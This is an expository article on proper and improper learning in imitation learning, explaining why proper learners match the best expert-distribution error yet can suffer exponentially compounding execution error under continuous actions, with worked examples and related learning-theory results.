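# Proper and improper learning in imitation: fitting the expert's data and performing at deployment

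## The two errors of an imitator, and what makes a learner proper

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it to train self-driving cars and robot arms. The first training stage of a language model is also a form of imitation learning, since the model learns to predict the next word that a human wrote. The learner produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Theorists usually assume that the expert's policy comes from some class, such as the class of smooth rules. They call a learning algorithm proper if its output always belongs to that class, and improper if its output can fall outside it.

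Even when an expert acts smoothly and predictably, there can be reason to let its imitator be jagged, random or dependent on the clock. For actions that vary continuously, like steering angles and motor torques, this depends on whether one wants to keep the error small in situations the expert got into or in situations the imitator gets itself into. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs families of problems in which the best proper learner does as well as any learner in the expert's situations, but every proper learner can be exponentially bad in its own.

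### The setting

Their setting is a control system that moves in discrete steps. At step $t$ the system has a state $x_t$, which is a list of real numbers, and the agent applies an action $u_t$, which is another such list. The next state is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

The function $f$ is the dynamics, which are deterministic and unknown to the learner. The expert starts from a state $x_1$ drawn at random from a fixed distribution and follows a deterministic policy $\pi^*$, so that $u_t = \pi^*(x_t)$. The learner receives only $n$ recordings of the expert, each $H$ steps long, where $H$ is the horizon. It cannot try out actions in the environment or ask the expert what to do in a state that the recordings lack (some methods, such as DAgger, depend on such questions). It must use the recordings to return a policy $\hat\pi$, which then runs for $H$ steps under the same dynamics.

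The simplest way to do this is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as a table of states and correct actions and fits a function to it by ordinary supervised learning. More sophisticated methods include inverse reinforcement learning, which works out which costs would explain the expert's behaviour, and offline reinforcement learning, which combines recorded data with known costs. All of these methods fall within the setting as long as they involve no new interaction. The negative results of Simchowitz and colleagues apply to all of them, because those results depend on the kind of policy an algorithm produces, not on how it finds that policy.

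The learner's ignorance of the dynamics $f$ matters a great deal. If it knew them, and knew that the expert keeps them stable, it could search only among policies that also keep them stable. The search might take an impractical amount of computing time, but the learner's errors would not compound.

### Fitting the recordings and driving the car

Take a car on a road, and let the state be its distance from the centre of the lane in metres. The road is slightly dished, so a car left to itself rolls a tenth of the way back to the centre at each step, and the driver adds a sideways correction $u$:

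$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t.$$

The expert steers by $u = -0.4x$, which halves the distance from the centre at every step. But the expert starts in the centre and stays there, so every recording shows only $x = 0$, $u = 0$. Real recordings are less extreme but have the same problem. Human drivers spend nearly all their time near the middle of the lane, so a network that learns only from them has few examples of getting back from the verge.

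Suppose that two imitators both have a bias of one centimetre after training. Imitator A steers by $u = 0.01 - 0.4x$, and imitator B by $u = 0.01 + 0.2x$. Both are a centimetre off on the recorded states, so no one could tell them apart from any recording. On the road, A's distance from the centre of the lane follows $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.01$ and settles at two centimetres. B's distance follows $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + 0.01$ and exceeds eleven metres after fifty steps.

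The *expert-distribution error* is the quantity on which A and B tie. It adds up, over the steps, the typical distance between the learner's action and the expert's on states that the expert visits:

$$R_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\, \big\| \hat u_t - \pi^*(x_t) \big\|^2 \Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \hat u_t \sim \hat\pi(x_t).$$

The subscript on the expectation means that the states $x_t$ come from runs in which the expert acts. The learner has the right answers only for these states, so it can estimate this error by holding back some of the recordings. Both imitators score 0.5 on this error over fifty steps.

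The *execution error* is the extra cost of letting the learned policy run:

$$R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\text{cost}(x_{1:H}, u_{1:H})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\text{cost}(x_{1:H}, u_{1:H})\big].$$

The first expectation is over the states that $\hat\pi$ itself brings about. These states depend on $f$, so the recordings do not determine the expectation. The cost is a sum over steps of a function with values between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than its inputs do. If the cost of a step is the distance from the centre, capped at one metre, then over fifty steps A's execution error is about 1 and B's about 32. Without the cap, a policy that went wildly wrong once in a million runs could have an enormous average error, and we would learn little about ordinary runs from the comparison.

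What happened to B is called compounding error. Each small mistake changes the later states, and the policy then makes its next mistake from a worse state. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the literature on it dates back to the introduction of imitation learning in 1988. Compounding error is fairly mild for discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, where one can count how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. Since a single slip can affect at most the $H$ steps of the whole run, the execution error is at most $H$ times the expected number of slips on the expert's states. This argument fails for continuous actions, because the learner almost never matches the expert's action exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this even for simple functions, those on the interval from 0 to 1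 whose slope never exceeds 1. From $n$ noiseless examples, a learner can get within a distance of order $1/n$ of such a function, but in the worst case the probability of an exact match at a new point is zero. So one has to measure distance, as the expert-distribution error does, and a small distance does not by itself guarantee good performance later in the run.

The system becomes unstable because of how B reacts to the state. The road itself has *exponential incremental stability*, which requires the effect of any disturbance on later states to die away exponentially fast. A nudge of size $\delta$, to the state or to an action, may shift the state $s$ steps later by at most $C\rho^s\delta$, for some constant $C$ and some $\rho$ below 1. This is called "exponential forgetting" in the slides for the paper, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning*. The dished road has the property with $\rho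 = 0.9$ on its own and $\rho = 0.5$ with the expert at the wheel. Even a driver who never looked up, and pushed the car a centimetre to the same side at every step, would end up only ten centimetres from the centre. In their main result, Simchowitz and colleagues require stability both for the system alone and for the system with the expert in the loop, but neither guarantees stability with an imitator in the loop.

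In the toy example, a cautious learner could prefer A, but a proper learner has no such safe choice in the paper's problem families. This is because the recordings fit two different systems, and any smooth reaction that stabilizes one destabilizes the other.

### Proper and improper learning

The distinction between proper and improper learning comes from Leslie Valiant's model of *probably approximately correct* learning. In this model, an unknown rule from a known class labels random examples, and the learner has to find, with high probability, a rule that errs on few new examples. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) defines an improper learner as one that may return hypotheses outside the class, so on some samples it can still return one inside it.

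One reason to look outside a class known to contain the answer is that searching within it can be computationally hard. The classical example is from Pitt and Valiant's 1988 paper, *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*. Let each example be a list of yes-or-no features. A $k$-term DNF formula is an "or" of at most $k$ terms, where each term is an "and" of features or their negations. For instance, ($a$ and $b$) or ($c$ and $d$) is a 2-term DNF formula. Pitt and Valiant showed that for every $k \geq 2$ no algorithm can learn these formulas in polynomial time and also write its answer as a $k$-term DNF formula, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which hardly anyone believes. Their proof turns a colouring puzzle into training data. The puzzle is to colour some objects with $k$ colours so that no listed group of objects is all one colour. Some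 $k$-term DNF formula fits the training data if and only if such a colouring exists, so finding the formula would mean solving the puzzle.

Learning becomes easy if the learner can write its answer in a different form. The formula above multiplies out to ($a$ or $c$) and ($a$ or $d$) and ($b$ or $c$) and ($b$ or $d$). This is a $k$-CNF formula, an "and" of clauses with at most $k$ entries each, and every $k$-term DNF formula is equivalent to one. To learn a $k$-CNF formula, the learner starts with every possible clause (about 20,000 for a hundred features and $k = 2$), removes each clause that some positive example violates, and returns the "and" of the rest. Pitt and Valiant remark that it is not a paradox for the larger class to be easier to learn. The larger class gives the learner more ways to write down a pattern, and the original task was intractable because the learner had to use one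 particular form.

Improper learning saves computing time in this example, since a proper learner with unlimited time to search could have learned from the same data. In other problems it saves data. *Proper vs Improper Quantum PAC learning* (2024) describes a class, based on the coupon collector problem, for which an improper learner needs on the order of $n$ examples to reach an error of $1/n$ and a proper learner needs on the order of $n \ln n$. Sometimes improper learning brings no important saving. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) shows that when the learner chooses which examples are labelled, any improper learner with an exponentially fast rate can be converted into a proper one with the same rate. Whether improper learning is better therefore depends on the problem and on what one measures, and in imitation there are two errors to measure.

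For imitation, Simchowitz and colleagues start from an *instance class* $\mathcal{P}$, a set of pairs $(\pi^*, f)$, each of which is a possible expert together with the dynamics which that expert controls. Write $\Pi(\mathcal{P})$ for the set of all policies that occur in these pairs. An algorithm is $\mathcal{P}$-proper if, for any sample of recordings, its output lies in $\Pi(\mathcal{P})$ with probability one. The true expert lies in $\Pi(\mathcal{P})$ as well, by construction. (The terms survive when the expert lies outside the class: as *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) defines them for that case, the class serves as a benchmark, and a proper learner still has to answer from within it.)

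This definition concerns only the policy, not the policy together with its dynamics. Suppose that $\Pi(\mathcal{P})$ consists of the steering rules $u = a + kx$ with slopes $k$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, each paired with roads on which it keeps a car steady. Then imitator B is a proper choice, even though it left the road. On a more deeply dished road, with $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$, its slope of 0.2 would multiply the distance by 0.7 at each step, and B would be an acceptable expert. In the families of Simchowitz and colleagues, too, every policy in the class stabilises the dynamics it is paired with but may destabilise others in the same family. A proper imitator therefore behaves like *some* expert, but possibly one for a different system.

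### Simple policies

The negative results cover more than proper learners, and to say how much more takes a few definitions. A policy is $L$-*Lipschitz* if its action never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the state. It is $M$-*smooth* if its second derivatives exist, are continuous and do not exceed $M$, so that the slope changes gradually as well. It is *Markovian* if the action depends only on the current state, and not on the time or on anything that happened earlier. A *simple* policy is a Markovian policy of the form

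$$\hat\pi(x) = \text{mean}(x) + z,$$

where the mean is Lipschitz and smooth, and the noise $z$ has the same distribution in every state. Deterministic smooth policies are simple, with $z = 0$. So are the common Gaussian policies with a fixed spread. A policy that tosses a coin between steering left and steering right, by an amount that depends on where the car is, does not qualify, because its noise changes with the state.

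In the families that Simchowitz and colleagues study, all experts are deterministic, Lipschitz and smooth, with common constants. Every proper algorithm therefore returns simple policies, and the classes of algorithms nest:

$$\text{proper} \;\subset\; \text{simple} \;\subset\; \text{unrestricted}.$$

The outermost class contains all policies, including those that are discontinuous, randomise arbitrarily, or depend on the time or the whole history of the run. The first inclusion holds for these families, but not by definition. If the expert class included policies that brake abruptly at some threshold, a proper learner could return a policy that is not simple.

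A policy can be improper and still be simple. Adding random noise with the same spread in every state to A's rule produces a policy outside the class, because all the experts in the class are deterministic. Changing A's slope to $-0.55$ also produces a policy outside the class, which stops at $-0.5$. Both policies are still simple, though the second needs a slightly larger $L$. The lower bound on execution error therefore still applies to them, because it holds for all simple policies, proper or improper. This is presumably why Simchowitz and colleagues write in their abstract that *highly* improper policies might escape the bound. They mean policies that are non-smooth or non-Markovian, or whose noise depends strongly on the state. The slides omit "highly" and call the policies that break the bound "improper", which is too broad if read literally, since the bound still applies to improper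 policies that are simple.

The central claim is that improper learning gains nothing on the expert's states but may gain a great deal at deployment. In these families of problems, the best proper algorithm, the best simple one and the best algorithm of any kind have exactly the same worst-case error on the expert's distribution. But for any algorithm that returns simple policies, some problem in the family has an execution error of at least a constant times $1.05^H$ times the best achievable rate of fit, up to a ceiling that depends on $L$ and $M$. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for a hundred steps and about 17,000 for two hundred.

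A proof that simple policies fail does not show that a particular complicated one succeeds. Simchowitz and colleagues show that when the dynamics themselves are unstable and the dimension is high enough, no policy avoids the exponential growth. Some evidence from robotics suggests that more complicated policies can help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares two kinds of non-Markovian policy. In action chunking, a robot carries out several predicted actions before it makes a new observation. In the other kind, the policy computes every action from an older state. On Libero-90, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, the two perform about equally well overall. The paper also shows that the error of a Markovian policy with a good supervised fit can grow as fast as $2^H$.

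## Why no learner beats a proper one on the expert's states

A learner that only has to do well on the expert's own states never needs a policy from outside the class, because it can replace any such policy with the nearest one in the class. If the class is convex and the error is a squared distance, the replacement is closer to the expert than the original was, whichever policy in the class the expert follows. The proof for a single decision is short, and it extends to whole runs because Simchowitz and colleagues design their problem families so that a recording contains only one decision that a learner could get wrong.

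### A single decision

Suppose that the expert sees a state $z$, which comes from a distribution $D$, and responds with one number, $g^*(z)$. The function $g^*$ belongs to a class $\mathcal G$. The learner knows $\mathcal G$ and $D$, receives $n$ examples $(z, g^*(z))$ without any noise, and returns an estimate $\hat g$. Its error is the root-mean-square distance

$$\|\hat g-g^*\| = \Big(\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\,|\hat g(z)-g^*(z)|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

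which is the expert-distribution error of a run with one step. The *minimax risk* is the error of the best algorithm on the worst expert:

$$\varepsilon_n=\inf_{\text{alg}}\ \sup_{g^*\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E\,\|\hat g-g^*\|.$$

The expectation is over the examples and the algorithm's random choices. We can think of this as a game in which the learner commits to an algorithm and an adversary then picks the expert. Letting the learner know $D$ strengthens the negative results, since they hold even with that advantage.

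The class must be *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Smooth functions whose derivatives stay below a fixed bound form a convex class, because averaging two of them cannot push a derivative above the bound.

A learner might return a rule that draws its action $\hat y$ at random each time it sees $z$. If $m(z)$ is the mean of that draw, then

$$\mathbb E\,|\hat y-g^*(z)|^2 = |m(z)-g^*(z)|^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat y).$$

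The variance of the learner's action adds to its error whatever the expert does, so the learner does at least as well by always playing the mean. For example, if the correct action is 0, a policy that picks $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has a squared error of 1, while always playing the mean has an error of 0. Training may also be random, for example because a neural network starts from random weights. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the functions that training might return is no further from $g^*$ than those functions are on average, so this randomness doesn't help the learner either.

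This leaves a deterministic estimate $h$, which may lie outside $\mathcal G$. Let $p$ be the member of $\mathcal G$ closest to $h$, also called the projection of $h$ onto $\mathcal G$. As *Learning subgaussian classes* (2013) notes, a closed, convex and non-empty class has exactly one such member. For every $g$ in the class, the *Pythagorean inequality* holds:

$$\|h-g\|^2\ \ge\ \|h-p\|^2+\|p-g\|^2.$$

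To prove it, walk a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $p$ towards $g$. Convexity keeps this point inside the class, so it cannot be closer to $h$ than $p$ is:

$$\|h-p-\alpha(g-p)\|^2\ \ge\ \|h-p\|^2.$$

Let $\langle a,b\rangle$ be the average of $a(z)b(z)$ over $D$. Expanding the left side gives $2\alpha\langle h-p,\,g-p\rangle\le\alpha^2\|g-p\|^2$. Dividing by $\alpha$ and letting $\alpha$ shrink to zero gives $\langle h-p,\,g-p\rangle\le 0$. So the triangle with corners $h$, $p$ and $g$ has an angle of at least 90 degrees at $p$. The squared length of the opposite side, from $h$ to $g$, is therefore at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two sides.

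For a numerical example, take two equally likely states and let the class consist of the constant functions, that is, of experts who act the same way in both states. The expert's action is 0.5, and a learner has returned 0.9 for one state and 0.3 for the other. Its squared error is

$$\tfrac12(0.4^2+0.2^2)=0.10.$$

The constant nearest to the estimate is its average, 0.6, which has a squared error of $0.1^2=0.01$. The projection reduces the squared error by $\tfrac12(0.3^2+0.3^2)=0.09$, which is the squared distance between the estimate and its projection.

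The learner can find 0.6 without knowing the truth. Had the expert's action been 0.2, the same projection would have lowered the squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, again by 0.09. The numbers add up exactly because the constants form a flat space, in which the angle at $p$ is a right angle. If the class contained only the constants up to 0.55, the projection would be 0.55. The two parts would then be 0.0925 and 0.0025, which add up to a little less than 0.10. (With noiseless examples, of course, a learner could read the constant off a single recording. The example only illustrates the geometry.)

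The smooth classes in the paper are not closed, because functions with continuous second derivatives can converge to a function whose second derivative jumps. A class may therefore have no member nearest to $h$, but the learner can pick one that is almost nearest. *Minimaxity and Efficiency in Exponential Family Regression* (2025) shows that if the chosen member's distance from $h$ is within $\eta$ of the infimum over the class, then its distance from the truth $g$ exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\sqrt{\eta^2+2\eta\|h-g\|}$. The learner can make $\eta$ arbitrarily small, so the minimax risk, which is an infimum, does not change.

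Projecting requires no additional expert data. *An Efficient Minimax Optimal Estimator For Multivariate Convex Regression* (2022) describes the classical procedure for the class of convex functions, which is to draw fresh states from the distribution, label them with the improper estimate's outputs, and fit a member of the class to these labels by least squares.

Following any algorithm with averaging and projection produces a proper algorithm. On every sample of recordings and against every expert in the class, the proper algorithm's error is at most the average error of the original algorithm on that sample. This inequality still holds after averaging over samples and taking the worst expert, so the minimax risk of proper algorithms is at most that of unrestricted algorithms. It also cannot be smaller, because proper algorithms are among the unrestricted ones, so the two risks are equal.

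*Minimax Choice of Projection Geometry under Linear Inequality Constraints* (2026) uses the same step from a result that holds for every outcome to one that holds in expectation, and its projection also has to use the distance that measures the loss. In imitation, that distance weights each state by how often the expert visits it, so the proof assumes that the learner knows $D$.

### From one decision to a whole run

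The expert-distribution error sums the errors in all $H$ decisions of an $H$-step run, but in the families of Simchowitz and colleagues only the first decision is hard. Each candidate in a family consists of an expert and its dynamics, written $(\pi_{g,\xi}, f_{g,\xi})$. The function $g$ comes from a convex class like the one above. The *hidden index* $\xi$ determines how the system behaves away from the expert's path and how the expert would react there.

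For the stable systems of the main theorem, half of the runs start in a ball some distance from the origin. The expert's action there is $g(x_1)$ along a fixed direction, and the next state is $g(x_1)$ along that direction minus the action. The expert's action therefore puts the system exactly at the origin, where it stays. The other runs start on a line segment through the origin. All candidate experts act identically on this segment and keep the system on it.

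The general argument uses three properties of such families. By Property 9.1, the opening action has the form

$$\pi_{g,\xi}(x_1)=\pi_0(x_1)+\tau\,g(z)\,v.$$

All candidates share the part $\pi_0$. The vector $z$ consists of the opening-state features on which $g$ depends, $v$ is a fixed unit vector, and $\tau$ is a fixed scale. By Property 9.2, once the opening state and action are fixed, the rest of the demonstration is the same for all candidates. By Property 9.3, changing $\xi$ while keeping $g$ fixed does not change the distribution of the recordings.

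These properties let us turn a regression algorithm into an imitation learner. The learner estimates $g$ from the opening actions, projects the estimate onto $\mathcal G$, picks any value of $\xi$ and returns the policy $\pi_{\hat g,\xi}$, which is proper. On the expert's states, this policy errs only in the opening action, by $\tau\|\hat g-g\|$, because all candidates act alike on the later states.

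One can also go in the other direction and use an imitation learner for regression. Given an example $(z,g(z))$, one can simulate a complete recording, because nothing else in the recording depends on the unknown expert. One then trains the imitation learner on the simulated recordings and reads its estimate of $g$ off its opening action, along the direction $v$. Any error in other directions only adds to its score. So imitation on the expert's states is exactly as hard as regression, apart from the scale:

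$$M(n)=\tau\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $M(n)$ is the minimax risk of unrestricted imitation learners in expert-distribution error. This is part (a) of Proposition 9.1. Part (b) adds that if $\mathcal G$ is convex, the minimax risk stays the same for any set of algorithms that includes all the proper ones. The simple algorithms are such a set.

For the stable systems, the detailed version of the main theorem (Theorem 1.A) gives the following result as its equation (8.1):

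$$M(n)=M^{\text{simple}}(n)=M^{\text{proper}}(n)\ \in\ \Big[\tfrac{\tau}{2}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \ \varepsilon_{n/3}+Ce^{-cn}\Big].$$

The three risks have the same value, which lies in the interval on the right. The lower end is a constant times the regression risk from $n$ examples. The upper end is the regression risk from a third as many examples, plus a term that vanishes exponentially fast. The constants $\tau$, $c$ and $C$ do not depend on the problem.

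The $n/3$ presumably comes from the two kinds of starting states. Only about half of the recordings start in the ball and contain an example of $g$, and it is very unlikely that fewer than a third do. With 900 recordings, Hoeffding's inequality puts that probability below $e^{-50}$.

A handful of noiseless examples would determine a linear $g$ completely, so Simchowitz and colleagues use functions of $k$ variables on the unit ball whose derivatives up to order $s$ are at most 1. A set of $n$ random examples leaves gaps about $n^{-1/k}$ wide. A bump that fits into such a gap can be about $n^{-s/k}$ high without breaking the bound on the derivatives, and the learner cannot tell whether the bump is there. Since such gaps make up a fixed share of the ball, $\varepsilon_n$ is of order $n^{-s/k}$. For four variables and two derivatives this is $1/\sqrt n$. Leaving constants aside, that is about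 0.033 for 900 examples and 0.058 for 300, so the interval in (8.1) is not very wide.

The horizon $H$ does not appear in the interval. Steps after the first add nothing to the optimal error on the expert's states and do not help the learner, so the results would be the same even with infinitely long recordings.

### The hidden index

The recordings carry no information about $\xi$, however many the learner collects. In the stable systems, $\xi$ has two possible values, each corresponding to a different system with a different expert. If a coin toss decided between them, no algorithm could use the recordings to guess the outcome with better than even odds.

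A wrong guess does not increase the error on the expert's states. The policies $\pi_{\hat g,1}$ and $\pi_{\hat g,2}$ may differ on other states, but they act identically on every state the expert visits. They therefore have the same expert-distribution error, and no set of held-back recordings can distinguish them.

The projection argument cannot distinguish between policies that differ only on states the expert never visits, because those states have zero weight in its distance. The nearest policy in the class is therefore unique only in its actions on the states the expert visits. *An Efficient Minimax Optimal Estimator For Multivariate Convex Regression* contains a similar case, in which the least-squares fit is unique only on the convex hull of the data points and the guarantee holds for every least-squares fit.

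Imitators A and B on the dished road were in the same position, since they tied at the centre of the lane. The recordings in the families here do contain something to learn, so the problem can't be put down to recordings in which nothing happens, as it might have been on the road. A learner can learn what they contain as well as anyone could and still not know how to react off the expert's path. It will have to react there, because if its first action is wrong by $\delta$, the next state lies $\delta$ away from the origin, in a direction in which the recordings give no information about the expert's reaction.

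An improper learner has no more information about $\xi$ than a proper one. If it performs better at deployment, it must be because its actions off the expert's path work tolerably well for both values of $\xi$.

### Equal risks do not make every optimal learner proper

When introducing the stronger version of their main theorem, Simchowitz and colleagues write that all optimal algorithms for the expert-distribution error are proper. They then restate this as saying that non-simple policies "confer *no advantage* on the expert data distribution". Only the restatement follows from equation (8.1), because the equation compares just the best algorithm of each kind. An improper algorithm could also be optimal, and many proper algorithms could be bad.

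A small problem shows both. There are two equally likely states, and the expert takes action $a$ in one and action $b$ in the other. The class contains all pairs with $a^2+b^2\le 1$, which is a disc and therefore convex. The learner gets one noiseless example, so it finds out either $a$ or $b$. A sensible learner copies the action it has seen and guesses 0 for the other. Its expected error is

$$\frac{|a|+|b|}{2\sqrt2},$$

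which is at most 0.5. No algorithm has a better worst case. To see this, consider the four experts with $a=\pm0.71$ and $b=\pm0.71$. Seeing one of their actions tells the learner nothing about the sign of the other, so its error, averaged over the four, is at least 0.5.

Changing this learner in a single case makes it improper but leaves it minimax optimal. If its example is the action 1 in the state where the expert plays $a$, the changed learner returns $(1,\,0.4)$, which lies outside the disc. Only the expert $(1,0)$ can produce that example. The learner's expected error against this expert rises from 0.354 to 0.495, which is still below its worst-case error of 0.5. Projecting its answer back onto the disc would reduce its error against this expert but not its worst-case error.

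A proper learner can also fall short of the optimum. Suppose it copies the action it has seen and guesses the largest value the disc allows for the other. It always returns a member of the class and reproduces its training example perfectly, but its error against the expert $(-0.71,-0.71)$ is 1, twice the optimum.

With noisy data, even the standard proper method can fall short. Least squares returns the member of the class that is closest to the observations. Chatterjee (2014), in *A new perspective on least squares under convex constraint*, gave an example of a convex class for which this method does not achieve the best worst-case rate. (He also proved that no other method beats least squares everywhere by more than a constant factor, so the failure is confined to some of the possible truths.)

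The gap can matter in practice. *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) discusses a convex class of functions of $d$ variables for which the best achievable squared error falls as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. With least squares, the error falls only as $n^{-2/d}$ when $d \ge 5$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For eight variables, the rates are $n^{-1/3}$ and $n^{-1/4}$, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data with the best method and 10,000 times as much with least squares.

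All of this is consistent with the projection argument, which projects a good estimate onto the class to make it proper, whereas least squares projects the raw observations. A learner who wants an estimate that is both proper and optimal may therefore do best to compute an improper one first and then project it. *An Efficient Minimax Optimal Estimator For Multivariate Convex Regression* does this, starting from an optimal improper estimator.

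## Which assumptions the optimality of proper learning needs

The projection argument assumes that the class is convex, that the error is a squared distance, that the learner knows how often the expert visits each state, and that the expert belongs to the class. Without convexity, or with another distance as the error, a proper learner can still come within a factor of two of the best learner of any kind. The gap can be far larger if the learner does not know the distribution of states or if the expert lies outside the class, and in some problems no proper learner succeeds. The examples below concern a single prediction, so the learner's actions do not affect the states it encounters.

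### A class with gaps

Suppose that the expert's action in some state is either $+1$ or $-1$, and that the recordings contain no information about which. A learner that answers 0 has a squared error of 1 in both cases. This answer is improper, since no expert in the class plays 0. A proper learner must answer $+1$ or $-1$, and it can do no better than choose by a coin toss. Its squared error is then 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2. The projection proof fails here because it relies on moving in a straight line from one member of the class towards another, and the points between $+1$ and $-1$ are outside the class.

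The size of the gap depends on whether one takes the square root before or after averaging over training runs. Simchowitz and colleagues take it before, for each trained policy. The coin toss then scores $\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 2=1$, the same as the answer 0.

This tie disappears with a second unknown state. If two states are equally likely and each has an unknown sign, answering 0 in both still gives a root error of 1. A proper guess gets both signs right a quarter of the time, one right half the time and neither right a quarter of the time, with root errors of 0, 1.41 and 2, which average 1.21. This average approaches $\sqrt2$ as the number of unknown states grows. The paper by Simchowitz and colleagues contains a similar class, consisting of all functions with values $\pm1$ on an infinite set of points. Its minimax optimal estimator repeats the observed values and predicts 0 everywhere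 else.

### Other measures of error

Now let $\|\cdot\|$ be any norm. Let $h$ be an improper estimate, $p$ the member of the class nearest to it, and $g$ the expert, who belongs to the class. Then

$$\|p-g\|\ \le\ \|p-h\|+\|h-g\|\ \le\ 2\,\|h-g\|.$$

The first step is the triangle inequality. The second holds because $g$ is in the class, so it cannot be closer to $h$ than $p$ is. Neither step needs convexity. Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data*, give this argument for every loss that is a metric and credit Tosca Lechner with pointing it out.

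Projection can double the error, even for a convex class. Take the constant functions on two equally likely states again, but measure the average absolute error. Suppose the expert always plays $-1$ and an improper learner has returned $+1$ for one state and $-1$ for the other, so its error is 1. Every constant between $-1$ and $+1$ is equally near to this estimate, and a learner that picks $+1$ has an error of 2. Under squared distance, the only nearest constant is 0, and projection reduces the root-mean-square error from 1.41 to 1.

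This is why Simchowitz and colleagues use squared distance. They note that the exact equality of the minimax risks relies on the Pythagorean theorem, and that average absolute error would give qualitatively similar results. A factor of two would make little difference to their main result, since $1.05^H$ exceeds 2 after fifteen steps.

The usual loss in classification, the share of wrong labels, is a metric, so the factor of two applies and in general cannot be improved. Suppose that exactly one of ten equally likely states calls for braking, and the learner has no data showing which one. The improper rule "never brake" is wrong in one state out of ten. A proper learner must choose one state to brake in. With probability 0.9 it chooses the wrong one and then errs in two states, so its expected error is 18 per cent. With a hundred states, the improper rule's error is 1 per cent and the proper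 learner's expected error is 1.98 per cent.

(Counting exact matches is no use for continuous actions, as noted earlier, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that total variation and Hellinger distance, two common distances between probability distributions, fail in the same way. Proper and improper learners tie on these measures only because all of them have the worst possible score.)

Language models minimise log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Log loss is not a metric, and even the factor-of-two bound fails for it. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and the class contains only these two forecasts. A forecast of one half is improper and has a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ in both cases. A proper forecaster who picks the wrong side has an infinite loss, because it gave the outcome probability zero.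 If the class also contained the probabilities in between, one half would be a proper forecast and the gap would vanish.

### Knowing where the expert goes

A learner that does not know the distribution $D$ cannot compute the projection, because it does not know how much weight to give each state. It could measure distances on the recorded states instead, but two functions that agree on those states may disagree on others.

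*Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) describes a problem in which a proper learner can need far more examples than an improper one. There are $d$ points, half of which form a hidden set $A$. The correct label for a point in $A$ is the name of the whole set, and the correct label for any other point is a star. The class contains one such function for each possible $A$. An improper learner can answer "star" everywhere until it sees a point of $A$, whose label identifies the set. To get its error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it needs on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples, however large $d$ is. A proper learner must choose a set containing half of the points even if it has seen only stars, and it needs on the order of $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. The problem also has an infinite version that only an improper learner can learn.

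The difficulty comes from not knowing $D$. Suppose there are 1,000 points and all examples are drawn uniformly from the 500 points outside $A$. After 50 examples, a proper learner has seen at most 50 of these points. Even if it has seen 50, it cannot tell the other 450 from the 500 points of $A$. If it names 500 of the 950 unseen points as $A$, on average about 237 of them should have a star, so it will err on about 47 per cent of new examples. The rule "star everywhere" never errs, and neither would a proper learner that knew $D$, since it could name the 500 points that never come up.

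Asilis and colleagues study learners that know $D$ but are judged by their error on the worst possible $D$. They find that this knowledge hardly reduces the number of examples that the best unrestricted learner needs. If that learner reaches an expected error of $\varepsilon$ when it knows $D$, then some learner without this knowledge reaches about $2.7\,\varepsilon$ from the same number of examples. Proper learners can benefit much more, because some problems can be learned properly only if the learner knows $D$.

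Asilis and colleagues also construct a proper learner that is within a factor of two of the optimum and does not use projection. Suppose an adversary draws the expert from a known prior. The learner computes each class member's probability given the examples, then returns one member at random with those probabilities. Given the examples, its answer and the truth are independent draws from the same distribution. By the triangle inequality, the average distance between them is at most twice the average distance from the truth to the best single answer. They then use a minimax theorem to extend this from a known prior to the worst expert, for problems with finitely many states and labels.

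When $D$ is unknown, it can be hard even to tell which classes have a successful proper learner. Asilis and colleagues give an example of three nested classes where the smallest and largest have one but the middle one does not. For some other classes, the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove that such a learner exists.

These are all worst-case results, but for a particular distribution the savings can be large, as *Relatively Smart* (2026) notes in its summary of the field. For a finite class, knowing the distribution reduces the number of labelled examples needed by at most a factor on the order of the logarithm of the class size, according to *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019). *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) finds a saving of that order for the $n$ functions that each return one bit of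 an $n$-bit string.

Requiring a learner to be proper is much less restrictive when there are only two labels. Every learnable class then has a proper learner, which returns a member of the class that fits all the examples. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) suggests why. It proves that learning a class under every distribution is equivalent to estimating $D$ in a distance tailored to that class, and such an estimate is the kind of information that projection needs.

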